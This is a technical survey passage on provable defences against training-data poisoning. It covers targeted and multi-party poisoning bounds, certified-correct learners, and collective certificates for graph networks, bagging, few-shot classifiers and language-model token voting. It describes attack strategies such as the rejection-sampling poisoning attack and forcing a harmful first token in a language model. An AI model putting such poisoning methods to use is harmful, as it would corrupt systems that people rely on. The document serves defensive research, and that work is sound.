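The conflict disappears if the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the data set, for instance as the square root of its size. Gao and colleagues prove that the targeted error can then shrink to zero. A very simple defence works if the attacker can't predict the training method's random choices. With 100 poisoned examples among a million, a model trained on 100 examples chosen at random has at least a 99% chance of avoiding all the poison. An attacker who knows the random seed can poison exactly those 100, so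 the defender then needs to take a vote among several models.

### When no rule is perfect

Real data often contain noise that no rule in the class can fit. Suppose the best rule has error e. Hanneke and colleagues give a deterministic method whose targeted error is at most a constant times e, plus a term of order ηd. They also prove that no deterministic method can always do better than about 2e.

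Suppose a single input has a noisy label, which is 1 with probability p. As p rises from 0 to 1, any sensible method switches from answering 0 to answering 1, so at some p it answers 1 on half of all possible training sets. Almost every training set is then within roughly √n changes of one that produces the other answer. An attacker who knows the test label can therefore make the method wrong nearly every time, while the best fixed answer is wrong at most half the time.

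A method that answers at random, with probabilities that change gradually as the labels change, has no such tipping point. Hanneke and colleagues left open how much randomness can help, and *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) takes up that question.

### An attacker who controls some of the parties

The VC-dimension result measures how many inputs a poisoner could attack. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, instead ask how far an attacker can raise the probability of one chosen failure, such as a wrong answer on a particular test input. In their model, m parties take turns supplying training data, and the attacker controls k of them. A parameter p limits how far each controlled party's data may depart from its honest distribution, with p = 1 meaning no limit. If the failure has probability μ without an attack, some attack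 raises it to at least about

μ^(1 − pk/m)

Before a controlled party sends an example, the attacker draws one from that party's honest distribution and simulates the rest of training at random. If the simulated model fails in the desired way, the attacker sends the example. Otherwise, the attacker draws another. Every example has its correct label and could have come from an honest party, so a filter for false labels won't catch it.

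With p = 1, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Failure without an attack | Attacker controls 10% of parties | Attacker controls 50% of parties |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7% | 22% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 10% |
| 1 in a billion | 8 in a billion | 3 in 100,000 |

Knowing the target matters here because the attack can only amplify a failure that sometimes happens anyway. With a large data set, a collapse in overall accuracy may have a one-in-a-billion chance, and it stays very rare under attack. A wrong answer on one borderline input may already have a 5% chance, so an attacker who knows that input in advance has a much likelier failure to amplify.

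The theorem applies to federated training with any rule for combining updates, including rules designed as defences. To keep the chance of a given failure below 1%, the chance without an attack must be below about 0.6% when a tenth of the clients are malicious, and below 0.01% when half are. Hiding individual updates from the attacker does not help, because the simulation needs only the shared model after each round.

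The attacker must be able to draw samples like those of every party. Mahloujifar and colleagues defend this assumption by analogy with cryptography, where security is defined against an adversary who has everything that might leak. The assumption is hard to meet in practice when clients' data differ widely. The attacker also picks the k parties before training starts. The proof shows that a random choice of parties achieves the bound on average, so the best choice does at least as well. They leave open whether choosing parties during training would help further.

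### Certifying that the answer is correct

Most poisoning certificates guarantee only that a prediction is unchanged. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) instead presents a learner that certifies correctness. For each input, the learner returns a label and a corruption level η. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the true rule belongs to the chosen class of rules and the attacker has corrupted at most a fraction η of the training data.

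To find η, the learner compares the best rule that labels x positive with the best rule that labels it negative. Suppose that, on 1,000 training examples, the first makes 4 errors and the second makes 31. If the attacker corrupted at most 30 examples, the true rule makes at most 30 errors, so it must label x positive. The learner returns "positive" with η = 3%. If the two error counts are equal, the learner abstains.

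This guarantee covers targeted attacks, even when the attacker prepares new poison for every test input. Such an attacker can't cause a wrong answer within the certified level but may be able to lower that level or force an abstention. Balcan and colleagues show that the inputs also safe from these effects are exactly those on which every rule that differs from the true one on at most a fraction 2η of the clean training data gives the same answer.

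No learner with this guarantee can do better. Suppose some rule within that distance of the true one gives a different answer on x. The attacker can relabel half of the training examples on which the two rules disagree. The resulting data could have come from either rule with the same amount of corruption, so no learner can be certain which answer is right.

The share of inputs that remain safe depends heavily on the data. In the two-circle example, a tilted plane can change the answer at any point, so no input is safe. If the inputs are spread evenly over a ball in nine dimensions and the rules are again planes through the centre, the learner stays confident on more than 80% of inputs when 1% of the data is poisoned. In 100 dimensions, the same formula guarantees only about 34%. The unsafe share still grows more slowly than the worst-case ηd, because it grows with the square root of the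 dimension.

Balcan and colleagues also show how to estimate the safe region from data that may already be poisoned. They suggest this for federated learning, where an attacker might control part of the data and be able to restart training at will. The operator could use the estimate to judge whether abstentions will stay rare or the system needs more data or better security.

### Why flexible models need a further assumption

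The guarantee becomes useless if the class of rules is too flexible. A large neural network can fit almost any set of labels, so for nearly every new input, one perfect fit to the training data labels it positive and another labels it negative. The learner then has to abstain even if nobody has poisoned the data.

*Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2024) deals with this by ranking rules by complexity. Given an input and a budget of b poisoned examples, its learner returns a class and two complexity levels. The first level is the complexity of a rule that assigns this class and makes at most b errors on the training data. Any rule that assigns a different class within the same error limit is at least as complex as the second level. The returned class is therefore correct if the attacker added at most b examples and the true rule is simpler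 than the second level. The learner abstains if the second level is no higher than the first.

For example, suppose the training examples at 1 to 10 on a line are positive, those at 11 to 20 are negative, and a rule's complexity is the number of times it switches class along the line. The test input is 5.5. A rule with one switch, between 10 and 11, fits all the data and labels 5.5 positive. With b = 2, a rule that labels 5.5 negative needs three switches, because any such rule with fewer makes at least five errors. The learner returns "positive" with levels 1 and 3, so the answer is correct if the true rule switches fewer than three times. With b = 5, a rule that switches once, just below 5.5, is also allowed and labels 5.5 negative, so the learner abstains.

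The user still has to decide how complex the true rule might be, which can't be determined from the data. For very flexible models, Blum and Saless suggest measures of complexity that depend on the input, such as the inverse of the input's distance from the rule's decision boundary. A rule then counts as complex if it labels a point negative when the points close around it are positive. This replaces an assumption about the whole class of rules with one about margins.

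Computation is another obstacle, since the basic version of either learner has to solve a new training problem for each test input. Blum and Saless avoid this in some special cases, such as rules on a line, where they store partial solutions from both ends of the data and combine them when a test input arrives.

### Attackers who react during training

Most of these guarantees compare a clean data set with a poisoned one that the attacker finished before training began. If a system keeps learning from its users, an attacker can watch the model change and choose each new poisoned example accordingly, for example to reinforce a backdoor that training on clean data has started to erase.

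Balcan and colleagues cover one such case, active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. It needs fewer labels this way, but the attacker can wait for each request and use the whole budget on those examples. They prove that a suitable algorithm can still give comparable correctness guarantees.

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose and Lessard, 2025) studies online learning more generally, focusing on models fine-tuned on feedback from people who may not be trustworthy. It cites earlier evidence that attackers who react during training can do significantly more damage than those who poison a fixed data set once. It presents a framework for computing a certified upper limit on the damage from such an attacker, and uses this limit to design learning algorithms that are harder to poison.

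## Can a certificate cover an attacker who chooses among targets?

A certificate can cover an attacker who chooses among targets if a single attack has to reach all of them. Such a certificate, called a collective certificate, gives a lower bound on how many predictions in a given set stay unchanged, however the attacker divides one budget among them. It suits models that make many predictions from one input, such as a label for every pixel of a photograph, and cases where one poisoned training set affects many test inputs.

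Suppose a model makes five predictions, A to E, from one input. Changing A takes one alteration, B one, C two, D three and E five. Each alteration affects only one prediction, and the attacker can make three. Separate certificates protect only E, because three alterations are enough to change any one of the others. But the attacker can't change all four at once. After changing A and B, the attacker has one alteration left, which is too few for C. At most two predictions can change, so the collective certificate guarantees that at least three stay the same.

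Counting each prediction separately gives the attacker a new budget for every prediction. This is right for an attacker who can submit a different altered image for each target, but too pessimistic for one who can alter only a single shared input.

### The optimisation for graph networks

Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues developed the method for graph neural networks in *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023, first published in 2021). One of their test cases is Citeseer, a network of 2,110 research papers linked by citations, where each paper has a list of yes-or-no attributes. The model predicts each paper's topic. With two layers, it bases each prediction only on papers up to two links away. This region is called the receptive field, and changes outside it don't affect the prediction.

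The method starts from an existing certificate for each prediction n, which gives the smallest number of changes pₙ at which its proof fails. Let bₘ be the number of changes the attacker makes at node m, and let tₙ be 1 if prediction n loses its certificate and 0 otherwise. With a total budget of r, the worst attack solves this problem:

maximise Σ tₙ over the target predictions

subject to Σ bₘ over the receptive field of n ≥ pₙtₙ, for every n

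and Σ bₘ over all nodes ≤ r

Subtracting this maximum from the total number of targets gives the number guaranteed to withstand the attack. When the separate certificates come from randomised smoothing, the vote shares and receptive fields alone cannot give a better bound.

Overlapping receptive fields help the attacker. In the example, if A and C both depended on one node, two changes there would break both and the third would break B, leaving two predictions intact. If all five predictions depended on that node, three changes would break A, B, C and D together, and the collective certificate would be no better than the separate ones.

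Solving this problem exactly takes too long on large graphs, so Schuchardt's group relax it by letting the attacker make fractions of a change and break fractions of a prediction. This can only add to the attacker's options, so the guarantee is still valid, though it may be weaker. In the example, the relaxed attacker breaks A, B and half of C. A real attack breaks a whole number of predictions, so the guarantee is still three survivors.

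On Citeseer, the average certifiable radius rose from 7 to 352 deleted attributes, and each certificate took 0.3 seconds. The average is taken over attack budgets and weighted by the share of predictions certified at each one, so large budgets count heavily even when few predictions remain certified. It doesn't mean that a typical paper withstands 352 deletions, and any single paper is as vulnerable as it was before.

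Extra limits on the attacker strengthen the result. On Cora-ML, a similar citation network, limiting the attacker to one deleted link per paper more than doubled the certified share at a total budget of 1,000 deletions. The method gains nothing if the attacker can freely add links, because any paper could then come within reach of any other.

### Fake nodes

*Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) covers an attacker who adds fake nodes, each with a limited number of links. The smoothed classifier deletes nodes and links at random before each vote. A fake node can influence a vote only if it and its links to the target remain after the deletion, and the proof assumes that any such influence changes the vote.

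In one Citeseer experiment, the classifier deleted 90% of links and 80% of nodes, so a fake neighbour and its link both remained in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of votes. With k fake neighbours, at least one remains linked in at most 1 − 0.98ᵏ of votes. Even a unanimous prediction loses its certificate when this bound reaches one half, which takes 35 fake neighbours.

The attacker had 140 fake nodes with up to four links each. All 140 could link to the same paper, so certifying each of the 100 target papers separately protected none of them. But the attacker had only 560 links in total. If attacking one paper takes 35 links, that is enough for 16 papers, which suggests that roughly 84 would remain certified. The full calculation, which also covers indirect paths, took about a minute and certified 81% of targets on average.

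When the attacker's budget is small, the relaxed collective certificate can cover fewer targets than separate certificates. With 20 fake nodes, it covered 97% of targets and separate certificates covered all of them. Lai's group recommend combining the two, which takes little extra work because both use the same votes.

### Localised smoothing

Applying the same optimisation to ordinary l2 certificates gives no improvement, because they don't depend on where in the image a change falls. If a single change is larger than the certified radii of several predictions, none of their guarantees apply.

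Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, get round this by using different noise for different predictions. To label a pixel, they add little noise to the part of the image around it and more noise to distant parts. The label can then withstand larger changes far away than nearby. If σ_d is the noise on input value d and p is the predicted label's share of the vote, the certificate covers every perturbation δ with

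Σ δ_d²/σ_d² < (Φ⁻¹(p))²

With equal noise everywhere, this is the usual ball of radius σΦ⁻¹(p).

Suppose a model makes one prediction for each half of an image. Each prediction uses noise with σ = 0.15 on its own half and σ = 1.0 on the other, and gets 97.7% of the vote, so Φ⁻¹(p) is 2. An attacker can break either certificate with a change of norm 0.30 in the matching half. Breaking both takes a norm of about 0.42, because the attacker has to alter both halves. If the attacker's budget is 0.35, separate certificates can't guarantee that any prediction stays unchanged, but the collective certificate guarantees that at least one does.

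On Pascal-VOC photographs, which the model divides into labelled regions, the collective calculation raised the largest certifiable radius from 0.45 to 1.15. But localised smoothing split each photograph into 15 cells and needed separate noisy copies for each. When ordinary smoothing used the same total number of copies, it gave the better combination of accuracy and robustness at most settings. Localised smoothing did better on Citeseer, where it improved both accuracy and certified robustness with the same number of samples. A graph network's prediction for each node depends mainly on neighbouring nodes, which suits the method.

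### One poisoned training set

Poisoned training data can affect every prediction, so a collective certificate can't exploit separate receptive fields. It can still help with voting schemes, because different predictions depend on different models.

Suppose five models vote between two classes and the attacker can corrupt one model. The winning votes come from models 1, 2 and 3 for the first test input, models 1, 4 and 5 for the second, and models 2, 3 and 4 for the third. Each result is three votes to two, so corrupting any one of the winning voters can reverse it, and certifying each input separately guarantees none of the predictions. But no model is a winning voter for all three inputs, so the attacker must leave at least one prediction unchanged.

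Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, turn this argument into an optimisation for bagging, in which models train on different samples of the data and then vote. The exact problem is too slow for large test sets. They therefore split the test set into batches and give the attacker the full budget for each batch, which keeps the bound valid. With 50 models and 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, they got these results:

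| Training images added or removed | Predictions certified separately | Predictions certified collectively |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7,268 | 7,854 |
| 10 | 5,320 | 5,912 |

The collective certificate reduced the number of unprotected predictions by 21% at the smaller budget and 13% at the larger one. With a larger budget, the attacker is more likely to find a combination of changes that breaks nearly all the weak predictions together. Once the attacker can reach more than half the models, the certificate guarantees none of the predictions. The calculation should also work for FLCert's disjoint groups of clients.

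*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents LeFCert-C, which protects classifiers that learn from a handful of examples. The user supplies a set of labelled examples, called the support set, with ten examples for each of five classes in the main tests. A pretrained model, such as CLIP for images, measures how far a test input is from each example and from each class's name. To limit the effect of poisoned examples, the classifier ignores the largest and smallest distances in each class. Ignoring four at each end worked best.

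The separate certificate lets the attacker divide the poisoned examples among the classes differently for each test input, while LeFCert-C allows only one division for the whole test set. There are 126 ways to place up to four poisoned examples in five classes, so the program tries them all and uses the worst. With four poisoned examples, certified accuracy rose from 71% to 85% on Tiered-ImageNet and from 15% to 31% on Citeseer. Each figure comes from a single choice of classes.

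With five poisoned examples, certified accuracy was zero for every method. An attacker can put all five in one class, where trimming four from each end no longer removes them all. The proof does not rule out that the remaining one changes every prediction.

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) computes exact certificates against flipped training labels. It found that collective robustness levelled off over a range of attack budgets, which nobody had reported before. The method works only for graphs of about Citeseer's size.

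Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, apply collective certificates to language models. They train 20 models on separate parts of the data and choose each token (a word or part of a word) by a vote among the models. The collective bound on whether the first token stays the same was at most nine percentage points better than the bound from separate certificates.

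The paper reports a much larger gain for a narrower guarantee, that an attacker cannot force a particular harmful first token. For the model Gemma2-2B with nine poisoned examples, the certified share of prompts rose from 26% to 95.5%. The higher figure conflicts with the paper's assumption that one poisoned example can control one model's vote. By the separate certificates, controlling seven well-chosen models is enough to force the harmful token on 34% of prompts. Nine models chosen at random would succeed on any such prompt more than half the time, so some set of nine must succeed on over 17% of all prompts, and a valid guarantee can't exceed 83%. The likely cause is an error in the optimisation as printed, which lets the attacker gain votes only from models that already vote for the harmful token.

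### Which predictions survive?

A collective certificate guarantees how many predictions survive, but not which ones. If it guarantees 81 of 100, the attacker may be able to choose which 19 fail. Someone who depends on one particular prediction is protected only by that prediction's separate certificate. In the five-prediction example, an attacker who needs just one success can get it with one alteration, whatever the collective guarantee.

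The defender must also list the targets in advance and have reason to believe that one budget covers them all. That assumption fails if the attacker can return with a new budget or send a new input for each target.

Most of these certificates count all targets equally, but an attacker may care much more about some than others. Suppose D is worth 10 and each of the other four predictions is worth 1, for a total of 14. The attacker's best plan is now to spend all three alterations on D. The other four predictions survive, so the guarantee of at least three survivors still holds, even though the attack has destroyed 10 of the 14 units of value.

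The graph optimisation can easily be changed to weight predictions by their value to the attacker. The attacker then maximises Σ vₙtₙ instead of Σ tₙ, where vₙ is the value of prediction n, and the constraints stay the same. Schuchardt and colleagues note that assigning different costs to altering different nodes would also be a straightforward extension. Estimating what each target is worth to an attacker is more difficult.

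### Removing weak targets or moving them

Defenders can also strengthen the weakest targets. The table shows what this achieves in the original example, with equal values and a budget of three:

| Protection added | Guaranteed survivors | Alterations needed for one success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| D needs two more alterations | 3 | 1 |
| A and B each need one more | 4 | 2 |
| Every prediction needs at least four | 5 | 4 |

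Protecting A and B limits the damage, but the attacker can still change one of the weaker predictions. Only the last row, which uses nine units of extra protection, makes every prediction take more alterations to change than the attacker can make. If D is worth 10, the best use of a single unit is to raise the number of alterations needed to change D from three to four, which cuts the largest possible loss from 10 to 2. Measures that identify weak targets can help the defender decide where to add protection, provided the defender then checks for the next weakest target.

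A manual check can add protection. Ghitu and Wicker give the example of an assistant that, before transferring money, flags the details with weak certificates so that a person can verify them. This removes a weak target if the person has an independent source for the correct answer. A reviewer who sees only the model's output may approve its mistake.

Another option is to improve the worst class or social group instead of the average. Suppose a model certifies 90% of images in one class and 50% in another, and retraining brings both to 68%. The attacker no longer gains by choosing the class, but can still choose among images within it. Given ten independent images from either class, there is a 98% chance that at least one is misclassified or uncertified.

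*Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* has the same limit, because its bound on the worst class's error averages over random inputs within that class. The bound is also on the smoothed classifier's ordinary errors, so it doesn't provide a certified radius. The paper's evidence that certified robustness also improves is experimental.

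The training penalty in that paper can also miss a weak class. It acts on the largest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix, excluding correct predictions. If a two-class model mistakes 30% of cats for dogs but never mistakes a dog for a cat, that eigenvalue is zero. The penalty works better when classes are confused in both directions, as similar classes often are.

Improving one class can also increase errors elsewhere. The reweighted adversarial training of Xu and colleagues, for example, raised the average error on unaltered images. By contrast, *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* found on real image sets that as the level of smoothing noise rose, certified radii grew but accuracy became more uneven across classes.

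Abstaining on weakly certified inputs, as GloRo does, prevents an attacker from changing an answer within the perturbation budget, but the attacker can exploit the refusals instead. This is a good tradeoff if a person can handle the refused cases, but not if a refusal stops an essential service or the attacker can send more cases than the reviewers can check.

### A checklist for certified results

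- **Who picks the input?** Certified accuracy describes randomly drawn inputs. If the attacker picks from a fixed list, look for the lowest radius on it. Also check whether the attacker can alter the input before anyone certifies it, since Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, designed an attack on graphs that reduces the share of certified predictions.
- **How many tries can the attacker make?** Count both candidate targets and repeated submissions. For a statistical certificate, check whether the failure probability applies to one run or to all of them together.
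- **What does the result average over?** It may be test inputs, members of a class, noise draws or training runs. An attacker who can choose any of these may do better than the average suggests.
- **Do the targets share one budget?** If one altered input or training set has to serve for every target, a collective certificate is appropriate. If the attacker gets a new budget for each target, use the separate certificates.
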